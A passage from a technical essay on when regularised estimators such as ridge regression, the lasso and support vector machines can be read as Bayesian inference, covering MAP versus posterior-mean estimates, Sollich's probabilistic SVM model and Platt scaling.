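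His example uses the symbols 0, 1 and 2. There is one expert for every sequence of zeros and ones in which the share of ones approaches some p, say 0.1. As long as the data follow an expert's sequence, that expert gives 1 a probability of 0.1 and 0 a probability of 0.9. Once the data depart from it, the expert predicts only 2s. If the data are one of these sequences, its expert loses about 0.47 bits per symbol. A forecaster outside the set that treats every symbol as the flip of a coin with p = 0.1 loses the same. A Bayesian who mixes the experts has to find the right one among a number that grows exponentially with the number of symbols, and on typical sequences this search adds another 0.47 bits per symbol to her loss. Her loss is then twice that of the coin forecaster, and more data do not help, because each new symbol leaves her with as much searching still to do.

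Ryabko concludes from the two theorems that, in practice, it is better to choose a set of hypotheses large enough to contain the true source than a smaller, more learnable set that leaves the source out. This holds even if no forecaster can bring the average loss down to zero for the larger set.

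## Reading a penalty as a prior

Steinhardt granted that many non-Bayesian methods correspond to a Bayesian method under a suitable prior. The best-known case is training that minimises a loss plus a penalty. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides of Bayes' rule gives

−log P(h | D) = −log P(D | h) − log P(h) + log P(D)

P(D) is the same for every hypothesis, so if the loss is −log P(D | h) and the penalty is −log P(h), the hypothesis that minimises their sum has the highest posterior probability. This is the MAP estimate. Polson and Sun (2017), in *Bayesian l0 Regularized Least Squares*, also start with the objective and derive the model from it, taking a likelihood proportional to exp(−loss) and a prior proportional to exp(−penalty).

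This only works if the exponentials can serve as probabilities. For every hypothesis, the likelihoods of all possible outputs have to add up to one, and those computed from the unmodified hinge loss of a support vector machine do not. The prior also needs a finite total, which rules out omitting the penalty, since that amounts to a flat density over an infinite range.

### Ridge regression

Ridge regression fits a linear formula to data by minimising

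Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

If each output carries Gaussian noise with variance σ², its negative log-likelihood is (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. If each weight has a Gaussian prior centred on zero with variance τ², the negative log prior is ‖w‖²/(2τ²) plus a constant. Summing these terms over all outputs, adding the prior term once, dropping the constants and multiplying by 2σ² gives the ridge objective, with λ = σ²/τ².

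Suppose someone measures a single quantity w once and reads 2, with σ² = τ² = 1. Ridge regression minimises (2 − w)² + w², so its estimate is 1. The full posterior is a bell curve centred on 1, and a bell curve peaks at its mean. With this prior and this likelihood, the estimate is the posterior mean as well as the MAP estimate, however many weights there are. (Weight decay in a neural network uses the same penalty, but the network's output is not linear in its weights and the agreement is lost.)

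Even here, the penalty does not determine the prior, because λ fixes only the ratio of the two variances. A noise variance of 100 and a prior variance of 100 also give λ = 1 and an estimate of 1, but the posterior standard deviation is then 7.1 instead of 0.71, so the same estimate is ten times as uncertain.

### The mode depends on the parametrisation

Suppose θ is a positive quantity, such as the failure rate of a machine, and the prior for log θ is a standard normal distribution. The most probable value of log θ is 0, which makes θ equal to 1. The density of θ itself is the density of log θ divided by θ. Its negative logarithm is ½(log θ)² + log θ plus a constant, which is lowest at log θ = −1, so the most probable value of θ is about 0.37. The two answers differ, even though the beliefs are the same, because the calculations use different variables.

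The ambiguity also affects how we read a penalty as a prior. Suppose an engineer adds ½(log θ)² to a loss, where θ is a failure rate. If we treat log θ as the parameter, the penalty corresponds to a normal prior on log θ with mean 0. If we treat θ as the parameter, the prior on log θ is normal with mean 1. The median failure rate is 1 under the first prior and about 2.7 under the second, but the engineer's estimate is the same either way.

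The same is true of the coin in the previous section. Laplace's forecast, (x + 1)/(n + 2), was the MAP estimate of p under Beta(2, 2). If we use the log odds of heads as the parameter instead, it becomes the MAP estimate under the prior that is flat in p.

Posterior means also change with the variable, since the mean of log θ corresponds to θ = 1 while the mean of θ is 1.65. But they answer different questions, because the first minimizes expected squared error in log θ and the second minimizes it in θ. The posterior predictive probabilities stay the same whichever variable we use. In *On Bayesian Estimation and Proximity Operators*, Gribonval and Nikolova (2018) consider the MAP estimate's dependence on the variable probably a more convincing objection to MAP estimation than another common one, that the estimates do not have the same distribution as the quantities they estimate.

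### The lasso and sparse solutions

The lasso replaces the squared penalty of ridge regression with a sum of absolute values, λ Σ|wⱼ|. It is popular because it sets many weights to exactly zero. For one measurement y of one quantity w, it minimises

½(y − w)² + λ|w|

The solution is zero when |y| is at most λ, and otherwise it is y moved toward zero by λ. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, this is the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior, whose density is proportional to exp(−λ|w|) and peaks sharply at zero.

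With λ = 1 and y = 0.8, the lasso's estimate is exactly zero, but the posterior mean under the same Laplace prior is about 0.39. The posterior mean is zero only if y is exactly zero. The Laplace prior is continuous, so neither it nor the posterior gives any probability to a weight of exactly zero, whatever the data. The lasso produces zeros because it takes the peak of the posterior, not because the prior expresses a belief that many weights are zero.

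Gribonval and Machart (2013), in *Reconciling “priors” & “priors” without prejudice?*, warn against concluding that the lasso suits quantities that really follow a Laplace distribution. They cite a proof about D weights drawn independently from a Laplace distribution and observed through n random linear measurements. Ordinary least squares, choosing the smallest solution when several fit, outperforms the lasso when n is below about 0.15 D, or about 1,500 measurements for 10,000 weights. Gribonval and Nikolova explain that Laplace draws are usually not compressible, meaning that a few large values do not approximate the whole list well.

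Steinhardt's test problem had only one measurement for every 100 coefficients, but nearly all the coefficients were zero, so he could expect a method based on absolute values to succeed. A Laplace prior gives probability zero to the set of all solutions with that many zeros, so Yudkowsky's Bayesian defence of the method needs a different prior.

Polson and Sun use the spike-and-slab prior, in which each weight is exactly zero with probability 1 − q and otherwise comes from a Gaussian, the slab. They write each weight as a switch (0 or 1) times a size, and look for the most probable combination of switches and sizes. When the slab is much wider than the noise, this is nearly the same as minimising half the squared error plus a fixed penalty of σ² log((1 − q)/q) for every non-zero weight.

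Here the mode can be badly misleading. Take q = 0.1, noise of variance 1, a slab with a standard deviation of 100, and a measurement of 3. The most probable combination has the switch on and a size of 3, and its density is ten times that of the best combination with the switch off. But the posterior probability that the switch is on is only 9%, and the posterior mean of the weight is 0.27. With the switch off, the measurement doesn't constrain the size, so the posterior is about 100 times wider than with it on, which outweighs its lower peak. A low probability is reasonable because a weight from such a wide slab would rarely be as small as 3, and noise produces a measurement of that size more often.

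### One penalty, two priors

Gribonval (2011), in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, gave a deeper reason not to read a penalty as a prior. He studied denoising, where the goal is to recover x from y = x + Gaussian noise. He proved that, for any prior on x, the posterior mean minimises squared error plus some penalty, and that this penalty is generally not the negative log prior.

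Polson and Sun show how to construct the penalty for a single quantity. It starts from Tweedie's formula for the posterior mean

E[x | y] = y + σ² (d/dy) log m(y)

where m(y) is the probability density of the observation, averaged over the prior. The posterior mean always increases with y, so each value z of the posterior mean comes from just one observation y. For z to minimise (y − x)²/(2σ²) + φ(x) over x, the slope of the penalty φ at z has to be (y − z)/σ². Working out this slope for every z and integrating gives the whole penalty.

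The resulting estimator is therefore both the posterior mean under the original prior and the MAP estimate under a second prior proportional to exp(−φ). In Gaussian denoising, the two priors are the same if the original is Gaussian, but they generally differ. Gribonval and Machart conclude that a penalty does not by itself imply a prior, because a Bayesian estimate also depends on which errors the user wants to avoid. The posterior mean minimises expected squared error, while the MAP estimate of a discrete quantity minimises the probability of being wrong.

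According to Gribonval and Nikolova, Martin Burger and Felix Lucka defended the MAP reading by showing that, for linear measurements with Gaussian noise and a smooth convex penalty, the MAP estimate minimises posterior expected loss for a particular loss function. The estimate therefore has a decision match under the prior that the usual reading assigns to it. But that loss function contains the penalty, so a user who changed her prior would also have to change her mind about which errors matter. Gribonval and Nikolova find it more natural to choose the task and the model separately, and then design a penalty to suit both.

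They also show that using squared error does not require assuming Gaussian noise. For a single quantity with additive noise, they prove that, under some mild conditions, the posterior mean minimises squared error plus a penalty for every prior if and only if the logarithm of the noise density is concave. Laplace noise meets this condition, so a user who minimises squared error plus a suitable penalty may be computing the posterior mean for a problem in which both the noise and the prior differ from those the MAP reading suggests.

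Some penalties match no posterior mean, so the correspondence doesn't hold in the other direction. Gribonval and Machart prove that when the noise is Gaussian and the measurements would determine the unknowns uniquely without it, the penalty that matches a posterior mean is always smooth. The lasso penalty has a corner at zero, so the lasso is not the posterior mean under any prior. Whatever the prior, some other estimator has a lower average squared error than the lasso, although the difference may be small.

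### The same penalty at two noise levels

A matching penalty may also stop matching when the amount of data changes. For a MAP estimate, a fixed prior gives a fixed penalty, and a change in the noise changes only the weight of the squared error. Liu (2026), in *Can one regularizer reproduce posterior means at two noise levels?*, proved that a fixed penalty cannot reproduce posterior means at both of any two different noise levels by changing only that weight, if the prior is confined to a bounded region and does not put all its weight on one point. The result covers penalties of any shape, including ones with corners and several minima.

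His simplest example is a quantity x that is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Someone observes it with Gaussian noise of variance t. Bayes' rule makes the odds of +1 against −1 equal to exp(2y/t), so the posterior mean is

E[x | y] = tanh(y/t)

For y = 1, this is 0.46 at noise variance 2 and 0.32 at noise variance 3. The MAP estimate is the sign of y, so it is +1 in both cases.

The penalty for the MAP estimate is zero at −1 and +1 and infinite everywhere else. The penalty that reproduces the posterior mean is finite from −1 to +1, and its shape depends on the noise. If the penalties for noise variances 2 and 3 are both set to zero at ±1, the first exceeds the second by (1 − z²)/12 at each point z. Adding a constant to a penalty does not change the estimates, but this difference varies from 1/12 at the centre to zero at the ends. Liu's general proof also relies on the difference being positive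 inside the region and approaching zero towards its farthest point.

Liu measured the cost of using the wrong one. The penalty for variance 2 adds 0.00258 to the mean squared error at variance 3, and the penalty for variance 3 adds 0.00200 at variance 2. A compromise penalty adds about 0.00056 at each. These costs are small beside the total errors:

| Mean squared error | Variance 2 | Variance 3 |
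|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.650 | 0.742 |
| Penalty for the other variance | 0.652 | 0.745 |
| MAP estimate, the sign of y | 0.959 | 1.127 |
| Always estimating zero | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The theorem rules out an exact match, but in this example the approximate match is excellent. The MAP estimate does far worse, and at variance 3 it has a larger squared error than an estimate that ignores the measurement. But it is the best choice for someone who has to name either −1 or +1, because it makes the fewest wrong guesses.

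Changing the sample size has the same effect as changing the noise. If each measurement has variance 6, the average of two has variance 3 and the average of three has variance 2. A penalty that gives the posterior mean after two measurements therefore doesn't give it after three, so a fixed prior needs a different penalty at each sample size. This differs from the minimax estimates of the coin's bias, which needed a different prior at each sample size.

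Gaussian priors avoid the problem, because a single ridge penalty works at every noise level. Liu also proves a partial converse, which is not restricted to bounded regions. If one penalty works at infinitely many noise levels that accumulate at some positive value, the prior must be Gaussian.

### Approximate matches in larger samples

Outside Gaussian denoising, one prior's MAP estimate can also exactly equal another prior's posterior mean. For a coin, if you multiply any Beta prior for p by p(1 − p), the MAP estimate under the new prior equals the posterior mean under the original at every sample size. This is why Laplace's rule matched both the posterior mean under Beta(1, 1) and the MAP estimate under Beta(2, 2).

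Okudo and Yano (2023), in *Matching prior pairs connecting Maximum A Posteriori estimation and posterior expectation*, look for such pairs in general statistical models. They require only that the difference between the posterior mean under one prior and the MAP estimate under the other shrink faster than 1/n. This requirement is weaker than Liu's, so their positive results do not conflict with his theorem.

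Their main example is logistic regression with a Gaussian prior on the weights. The usual ridge penalty gives the MAP estimate, which differs from the posterior mean. Okudo and Yano add a second penalty

½ log det Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

where pᵢ is the predicted probability for example i and det is the determinant of the matrix. The extra term favours weights that make confident predictions, so it works against some of the shrinkage that the ridge penalty causes. In simulations with 16 to 512 examples drawn from a logistic model, the adjusted estimate was closer to the posterior mean than the ridge estimate was. On a dataset of genuine and forged banknotes, it was also closer except in small samples. With 512 simulated examples, computing it took 0.17 seconds, against 46 seconds for the posterior mean.

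The method is useful for approximating a posterior mean, but the second "prior" is odd. It contains the inputs xᵢ, so nobody could write it down before seeing them. Its form also depends on the parametrisation, and for some parametrisations no matching pair exists.

### Tuned penalties

The correspondence described so far requires λ to be fixed in advance. In practice, users often choose λ, like the constant C of a support vector machine, by testing values on held-out examples. In cross-validation, they hold out each part of the data in turn and keep the value with the lowest average error. The Gaussian corresponding to this λ depends on the data, so it isn't a true prior.

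Tomaso Poggio raises a related problem in *Bayesian Interpretations of Regularization*, his lecture slides for a machine-learning course at MIT. When the loss is summed over examples, a fixed prior and a fixed noise level imply the same λ however many examples there are. But a standard condition he gives for the method to converge on the right function is that λ grows without limit as the number of examples n increases, for instance like log n. Since λ = σ²/τ², growth like log n with fixed noise means the prior variance would have to halve between 100 and 10,000 examples. Poggio adds that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a fixed λ may also work, but a user who increases λ this way has no single prior.

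Empirical Bayes also chooses the prior from the data, but it picks the τ² that gives the observed data the highest probability after averaging over all the weights. Suppose ten unrelated quantities have one measurement each, with noise of variance 1, and the squares of the measurements add up to 20. Under a prior of variance τ², each measurement has variance 1 + τ², and the best fit sets this equal to the average square, which is 2. The fitted prior then has variance 1, and the estimates are half the measurements. If the squares had added up to 40, the fitted prior would have had variance 3. The James–Stein estimate uses the same idea with a slightly different formula.

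Cross-validation can't choose λ in this example. Ridge regression predicts zero for a held-out measurement at every value of λ, because the other nine measurements carry no information about its quantity. Empirical Bayes can choose λ because it assumes that all ten quantities come from one distribution, whose width can be estimated from the spread of the measurements. That assumption can be wrong, and cross-validation relies on it less because it scores predictions directly.

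The two scores differ even when both are available. By the multiplication rule, the probability of all the data is the product of the forecasts for each example given the ones before it. Empirical Bayes therefore includes forecasts made from little or no data, when the prior matters most. Cross-validation usually scores forecasts made after the model has seen most of the examples, so a poor prior that the data soon correct may score only slightly worse than a good one.

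A fully Bayesian analysis would also put a prior on τ² and average over it. The resulting prior on the weights is a mixture of Gaussians of different widths, fixed before seeing the data. When the data determine τ² closely, averaging gives nearly the same estimate as using the best single value. A well-tuned ridge regression can therefore come close to Bayesian inference under a fixed prior, but that prior is the mixture, not the Gaussian corresponding to its final penalty.

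## Support vector machines as Bayesian inference

SVM training minimises a penalty plus a loss, so we can try to read it the way we read ridge regression. The objective is

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

with f(x) = w·φ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the list of features whose inner products the kernel computes. The penalty converts to a prior, but the hinge loss does not convert to a likelihood. Sollich (2002), in *Bayesian Methods for Support Vector Machines*, worked out what else one has to assume before SVM training counts as MAP estimation.

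### The kernel as a prior over functions

The penalty gives exp(−½‖w‖²), a Gaussian prior under which the weights are independent, with mean zero and variance one. Leaving the offset b aside, f(x) is a linear combination of these weights, so its values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, which makes the prior over f a Gaussian process. The covariance between f(x) and f(x′) is φ(x)·φ(x′), which is the kernel K(x, x′). Choosing a kernel therefore means choosing how strongly the function's values at different inputs are correlated under the prior.

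A popular choice is the radial basis function kernel

K(x, x′) = K₀ exp(−|x − x′|² / (2l²))

The length scale l sets how quickly the function varies. With l = 0.1, the prior correlation between the function's values at two inputs is 0.88 when the inputs are 0.05 apart, 0.61 when they are 0.1 apart and 0.01 when they are 0.3 apart. The regions that receive a single label therefore tend to be roughly as wide as l. Functions drawn from this prior are very smooth. Replacing the squared distance with the plain distance, as in exp(−|x − x′|/l), makes both the functions and the boundaries between classes jagged.

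The amplitude K₀ also expresses a belief about how wide the zones of doubt between the classes are. Typical values of f are about √K₀ in size, so f crosses the strip between −1 and 1 over a distance of about l/√K₀. With l = 0.1, this distance is 0.03 when K₀ is 10 and 0.1 when K₀ is 1, so a small K₀ suits someone who expects wide zones. *Model Selection for Support Vector Machine Classification*, a sequel to Sollich's paper, gives each input variable its own length scale. If a variable's length scale is long, f hardly changes with that variable, so the variable has little relevance.

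Polynomial kernels look odd from this point of view. With K(x, x′) = (1 + x·x′)ᵖ on a unit square, Sollich calculates that typical values of f are 15.6 times as large in one corner as in the opposite corner when p = 5, and 243 times as large when p = 10. He expects such kernels to be a poor choice for most problems, unless strong prior knowledge supports that much variation.

The objective does not penalise the offset b, so b needs separate treatment. Sollich gives it a Gaussian prior too, but advises against a very wide one, at least for kernels like the radial basis function. If the prior on b were very wide, b would outweigh the rest of the function, and nearly every function drawn from the prior would give all inputs the same label.

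### The hinge loss does not define a likelihood

Support vector machines can also predict real numbers, and in that version both terms of the objective have a Bayesian interpretation. The loss is C max(0, |y − f(x)| − ε), which ignores errors smaller than ε. The exponential of the negative loss, as a function of y, is a flat-topped curve centred on f(x). Changing f(x) shifts the curve sideways without changing the area under it, so dividing by the same constant turns it into a probability density for every f. Sollich credits this interpretation to Pontil, Mukherjee and Girosi.

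With only two labels there is nowhere to slide. Sollich starts from

q(y | f) = exp(−C max(0, 1 − y f)) / (1 + exp(−2C))

where the denominator is just large enough to keep the two labels' total from exceeding one. For C = 1 the formula gives:

| | f = 0 | f = 1 | f = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label +1 | 0.324 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Label −1 | 0.324 | 0.119 | 0.016 |
| Total | 0.648 | 1.000 | 0.897 |

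The totals are the same at −1 and −3, with the labels swapped. Changing the constant in the denominator would multiply every total by the same factor, so it could not make them all equal one.

The obvious remedy is to divide each entry by its column's total. At f = 3, the label +1 would then get probability 0.982. This produces a valid likelihood but changes the loss. For f between −1 and 1, the new loss is log(1 + exp(−2C y f)), the loss of logistic regression. The hinge loss is zero once y f reaches 1, but the new loss stays positive. With C = 1, it is 0.127 at y f = 1 and 0.018 at y f = 3. Every example therefore affects the solution, which no longer depends on just a few support vectors.

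Normalisation also changes the solution. With a single training example labelled +1, no offset, C = 1 and K(x, x) = 1, the SVM minimises ½f² + max(0, 1 − f), where f is the output at that input, which gives f = 1. The normalised version minimises ½f² + log(1 + exp(−2f)), which gives f = 0.52. Its MAP estimate is therefore a different classifier from the SVM, though still a reasonable one.

### Sollich's repair

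Sollich keeps the hinge loss and treats the missing probability as a third outcome, "don't know". His model generates a dataset of n examples as follows:

1. Draw a function f from the Gaussian process.
2. Draw an input x from some distribution Q(x).
3. Label it +1 or −1 with the probabilities q. With the remaining probability, discard f and all the examples so far, and return to step 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are n labelled examples.

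The restarts favour functions that rarely trigger them. Let ν(f(x)) be the total probability of the two labels at x, and N(f) its average over inputs drawn from Q. A function gets through n examples with probability N(f)ⁿ, so its prior density gains that factor. Inputs where ν is small also become rarer, and their density becomes Q(x) ν(f(x)) / N(f). Each label's probability, given that some label appeared, is q/ν. The joint density of the function and the data is then proportional to

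prior(f) × N(f)ⁿ × Π [Q(xᵢ) ν(f(xᵢ)) / N(f)] × [q(yᵢ | f(xᵢ)) / ν(f(xᵢ))]

Every ν and all n copies of N(f) cancel. The factors that still depend on f are the Gaussian process prior and the original hinge terms. The SVM solution maximises their product, so SVM training is exact MAP estimation in a proper probability model. *Bayesian Multicategory Support Vector Machines* (Zhang and Jordan, 2006) uses a similar cancellation for problems with more than two classes.

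This interpretation requires two assumptions that few SVM users would recognise as their own. The first is that the prior depends on the number of examples, as it did for the minimax estimate of a coin's bias. For example, one function might stay close to 0 for almost all inputs, and another close to 3 or −3. With C = 1, each extra example in the design multiplies the prior odds in favour of the second function by 0.897/0.648, or about 1.38. Planning for 10 examples multiplies the odds by 26, and planning for 50 by about 11 million, before anyone has seen a label.

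Sollich admits that ignoring the last example in a model built for n + 1 examples does not give the model for n. He thinks this hardly matters to someone with a single dataset of fixed size, but says the framework may be inappropriate when examples keep arriving. The effect on typical functions can also be mild. Functions he sampled from the prior for 50 examples looked much like those from the plain Gaussian process, except that they tended to avoid values between −1 and 1.

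The other assumption is that inputs are scarcer near the boundary. With C = 1 and a uniform Q, inputs where f = 0 are 65% as common as inputs where f = 1. This is plausible for a camera that sorts bananas from tomatoes, because few objects lie halfway between. It is much less plausible for a diagnosis that depends on a blood-pressure threshold, because many patients are close to it. If C is below log 2, or about 0.69, the assumption partly reverses, and inputs on the boundary become more common than inputs far from it. SVM training still works well with such values of C, but Sollich concedes that the model is then less intuitive.

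Franc, Zien and Schölkopf (2011), in *Support Vector Machines as Probabilistic Models*, object to the "don't know" outcome. Its probability is zero at the edge of the margin and rises again further out, to 0.10 at f = 3 in the table above. If it measured doubt, there would be more doubt about clear cases than about cases at the edge of the margin. This is a reason not to treat "don't know" as a real answer. It is a weaker objection to the predictions, because examples with that outcome are excluded from the final dataset, and among the rest the probability of +1 rises from 0.88 at f = 1 to 0.98 at f = 3.

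### A maximum-likelihood reading

Franc and his colleagues do without a prior. They drop the offset and write w = τu, where τ is the length of w and the unit vector u is its direction. With equal costs for the two classes, they take the joint density of an input and its label to be

p(x, y) = Z(τ) h(x) exp(−½ max(0, 1 − y τ u·x))

where h(x) may be any suitable function that depends only on the distance of x from the origin. Turning u just rotates this density around the origin, so the normalising constant Z depends on τ but not on u. For a fixed τ, the most likely direction is therefore the one with the smallest total hinge loss.

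The SVM solution also has that direction. The penalty depends only on the weight vector's length, so the solution must have the smallest hinge loss among vectors of its length. For every value of C, there is therefore a value of τ at which maximum likelihood gives the same classifier as the SVM.

On this reading, the penalty sets the length of the weight vector rather than expressing a belief about the weights. But nobody knows which τ matches a given C until they have trained the SVM, and a different dataset would generally need a different τ. Treating τ as unknown brings back Sollich's difficulty, because the likelihood of n examples contains Z(τ)ⁿ. A prior on τ would have to cancel this factor to recover the SVM objective, so it would again depend on n.

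In both models, inputs are also scarcer near the boundary. Franc and colleagues think earlier attempts failed partly because people assumed that an SVM models only the labels, not the inputs. Their model also explains the common practice of penalizing errors on the rarer class more heavily. With equal penalties, the model makes the two classes equally common, and a higher penalty for one class makes that class rarer.

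### Pseudo-likelihoods and Bayesian SVMs

Other researchers leave the loss unchanged and accept that it isn't a likelihood. Polson and Scott (2011), in *Data Augmentation for Support Vector Machines*, call exp(−2 max(0, 1 − y f(x))) a pseudo-likelihood and its product with the prior a pseudo-posterior. They say they could have normalised each term but did not, because the unnormalised version leads to the traditional SVM estimate.

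Their contribution is a way to compute with it, based on the identity

exp(−2 max(0, u)) = ∫₀^∞ N(u; −λ, λ) dλ

where N(u; m, v) is the normal density with mean m and variance v. Setting u = 1 − y f(x) gives every training example its own extra variable λ. With a Gaussian prior, the weights have a Gaussian distribution once the λs are known, and each λ is easy to draw once the weights are known. A computer can alternate between the two and so sample from the whole pseudo-posterior instead of finding only its peak. It can also replace the usual penalty with a spike-and-slab prior, which Polson and Scott tried on a spam-filtering dataset.

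The spread of these samples is harder to interpret. A true likelihood fixes how strongly each example should count, but a loss has no natural scale. Statisticians therefore define a generalised posterior, proportional to the prior times exp(−η × loss), and must choose the learning rate η. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026) presents a method for choosing η and applies it to a linear SVM, using Polson and Scott's sampler. Increasing η makes the posterior narrower, so the error bars around the weights depend on the method used to choose η as well as on the data and the prior.

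Researchers differ in how strictly they observe the distinction. *Mean field variational Bayesian inference for support vector machine classification* (2013) notes that the pseudo-likelihood is not a true likelihood but explicitly ignores the difference. *Fast Parallel SVM using Data Augmentation* (2015) is stricter and also calls the Gaussian factor a "pseudo-prior", because the true prior of a normalised model would normally be different. Sollich's factor N(f)ⁿ is an example of that difference.

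In *Scalable Approximate Inference for the Bayesian Nonlinear Support Vector Machine*, Wenzel, Deutsch and colleagues combine the pseudo-likelihood with a Gaussian process prior and compute an approximate posterior. On four small datasets, their method's error rates were close to those of a standard SVM: 12.5% against 13.5% on sonar signals, 22.8% against 24.7% on diabetes cases, 1.0% for both on crabs, and 2.0% against 1.6% on handwritten digits.

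They present class probabilities as a benefit of the method, but compute them from the cumulative normal curve rather than the hinge loss. When f is known to be 1, this curve gives the label +1 a probability of 0.84, whereas normalising the pseudo-likelihood used in training would give 0.98. Because training and prediction use different rules for the labels, the forecasts are not the posterior predictive probabilities of a single Bayesian model. The reported experiments measure classification errors but not the accuracy of the probabilities.

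### What an SVM's output says about probability

Someone could instead take the ordinary SVM output f(x) and convert it to a probability with Sollich's normalised formula, which between −1 and 1 is

P(+1 | f) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2C f))

But the trained classifier doesn't determine C. If we multiply C by four and divide the kernel by four, f stays the same at every input, but the probability at f = 0.5 rises from 0.73 to 0.98. Held-out classification errors can't distinguish the two settings because both give the same labels. The ridge penalty was similarly ambiguous because it fixed only the ratio of two variances.

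Sollich chose C by empirical Bayes and tested the method on 50 examples generated from his own model with C = 2. When he held the product of C and K₀ at its true value, the estimate of C was about 1.9 with the normalised model and about 1.2 with the unnormalised one. The missing probability therefore affects practical results as well as the theory. The method was less successful at estimating the amplitude K₀, which it made arbitrarily large, apparently because the 50 labels happened to contain no visible noise.

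With all the settings at their true values, the plain SVM output gave probabilities reasonably close to those from a full average over the posterior, while the posterior mean of f gave overconfident probabilities. The SVM's outputs were generally smaller in magnitude than the posterior means, which partly made up for ignoring the uncertainty about f. Sollich regards these findings as tentative and the test as benign, since the data came from exactly the kind of model the method assumes.

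A large sample creates a more basic problem. Suppose that many training examples share an input at which +1 has probability 0.6. An output f between −1 and 1 costs on average

0.6 (1 − f) + 0.4 (1 + f) = 1 − 0.2 f

which is lowest at f = 1. Beyond 1 the positive examples cost nothing more and the negative ones cost ever more, so the best output is exactly 1. If the probability were 0.99, the average cost would be 1 − 0.98 f and the best output would still be 1. The hinge loss rewards finding the more probable label and gives no reason to record how probable it is.

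Ingo Steinwart proved that SVMs approach this limit. Bartlett and Tewari (2007) report in *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities* that his results require a universal kernel, meaning one rich enough to approximate any continuous function, and a penalty that shrinks slowly enough as the data grow. The output then converges to +1 wherever +1 is the more probable label, and to −1 wherever −1 is. Sollich's formula with C = 1 would give +1 a probability of 0.88 at every input where the output is 1, whether the true probability was 0.6 or 0.99.

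Franc and colleagues point out two limits to the theorem. On a finite sample, the outputs usually spread over a much wider range, and the widely used linear kernel is not rich enough for the theorem to apply. Outputs from such machines may carry some information about probability, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

### Sparseness and probabilities

The loss of the probabilities is closely tied to an advantage of SVMs, that they need only some of the training examples to make predictions. Suppose that the less likely label has probability 10% at every input. Where the majority label is +1 and the output has settled at 1, the 10% of examples labelled −1 all pull the output down with the maximum weight. About as many positive examples are enough to balance them, and the rest can have zero weight. So about 20% of the examples become support vectors, which agrees with another theorem of Steinwart's,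 that the fraction of support vectors tends to twice the lowest achievable error rate.

Squaring the hinge loss makes it possible to recover the probabilities from the output. If the label +1 has probability p, the best output is 2p − 1, which is 0.2 for p = 0.6 and 0.98 for p = 0.99. But all the positive examples now continue to affect the fit, and every example in the 10% case becomes a support vector.

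Bartlett and Tewari show that this trade-off is general for convex losses of this kind. If a loss lets users recover probabilities in some range around one half, all the examples whose probabilities lie in that range become support vectors. In their example, a mixture of one third squared hinge loss and two thirds ordinary hinge loss lets users recover probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75, and in the 10% case it makes about 40% of the examples support vectors. Users who care only about doubtful cases can therefore keep some of the sparseness.

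### Platt scaling

Most users who want probabilities from an SVM add them after training. Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, proposed training an SVM as usual and then fitting an S-shaped curve to its outputs:

P(+1 | f) = 1 / (1 + exp(A f + B))

A and B are the values that make the observed labels most probable. Platt knew he could instead train a kernel classifier on a proper likelihood from the start, but this would have lost the sparseness of the SVM. *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, by Lin, Lin and Weng, later gave an algorithm for fitting A and B that provably converges and avoids numerical problems.

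Fitting the curve requires examples that the SVM has not trained on. Training pushes the SVM's outputs for the training examples towards the correct side, so they look more decisive than its outputs for new examples. The instructions for Gist, an SVM software package, tell users to use completely separate data for training the SVM, fitting the curve and running the final test.

For SVM outputs between −1 and 1, Sollich's formula is the special case of Platt scaling with A = −2C and B = 0. Platt scaling estimates the slope from labels, which avoids the problem of the undetermined C. Franc and his colleagues say that it works well and has become the standard method, although it doesn't explain why an SVM's outputs should be related to probabilities.

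Fitting a curve to the SVM's outputs can't restore information that the SVM has discarded. Suppose that the label +1 has probability 0.6 at half of the inputs and 0.99 at the other half, and that the SVM outputs 1 at all of them. The fitted curve will give about 0.8 everywhere. These forecasts are calibrated, because +1 occurs about 80% of the time, but they are wrong for every input. If later cases came mostly from the first half, the forecasts would no longer be calibrated, even though the relation between inputs and labels had not changed.

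### The four senses of correspondence

The SVM's solution is exactly a MAP estimate, as long as the prior may depend on the number of examples and the model may include an assumption about the inputs. This match covers only the peak of the posterior, and the rest of the posterior matters when inputs change. With a radial basis function kernel and no offset, the SVM's output falls towards zero far from all training examples. It can also be near zero in the middle of the training data, where examples with opposite labels lie close together. The output alone doesn't show which case applies, but the posterior differs between them. Where there are many conflicting examples nearby, f almost certainly lies roughly between −1 and 1, whereas far from any example it may be as large as √K₀ allows.

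Under the same prior, the SVM's decisions only approximate the Bayesian's. To minimize expected errors, a Bayesian labels each new input by a vote over all the functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The SVM uses only the most probable function. According to Sollich, Herbrich, Graepel and Campbell treat the SVM as an approximation to this vote, but a single function generally can't reproduce it exactly. A different prior might give exactly the SVM's labels at a particular sample size. Wald's theorem would guarantee such a prior if its conditions held and no other rule dominated the SVM, but both would have to be proved. An exact match matters less in large samples. With a universal kernel, the SVM's error rate approaches the lowest achievable, as does that of any Bayesian who learns the true probabilities, so the two can keep disagreeing only where the labels are almost equally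 likely.

An SVM's predictions can't be compared with Bayesian ones until someone adds probabilities. Sollich's model does this, but it uses a different prior for each sample size. Platt's curve, which is added outside the SVM, also gives probabilities, but the way users fit it doesn't ensure that successive forecasts satisfy the martingale condition.

Whether the prior matches the user's beliefs depends on the user. An engineer who knows how far a sensor reading must move before the diagnosis is likely to change can set the length scale accordingly, and the Gaussian process prior then expresses something she believes. To accept the rest of Sollich's model, she would also have to expect few readings near the boundary, and her beliefs about the function would have to depend on how many readings she planned to collect.

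## Infinitely wide neural networks and Gaussian processes

An SVM user chooses a Gaussian process prior by choosing a kernel. Someone who trains a neural network makes no such choice, and may not even add a penalty that could serve as a negative log prior. But if the network's layers are infinitely wide, we can work out exactly how it relates to a Gaussian process. The relationship depends on whether the network is trained by Bayesian inference, by gradient descent on all its weights, or by gradient descent on the last layer alone.

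### An untrained network is a random function

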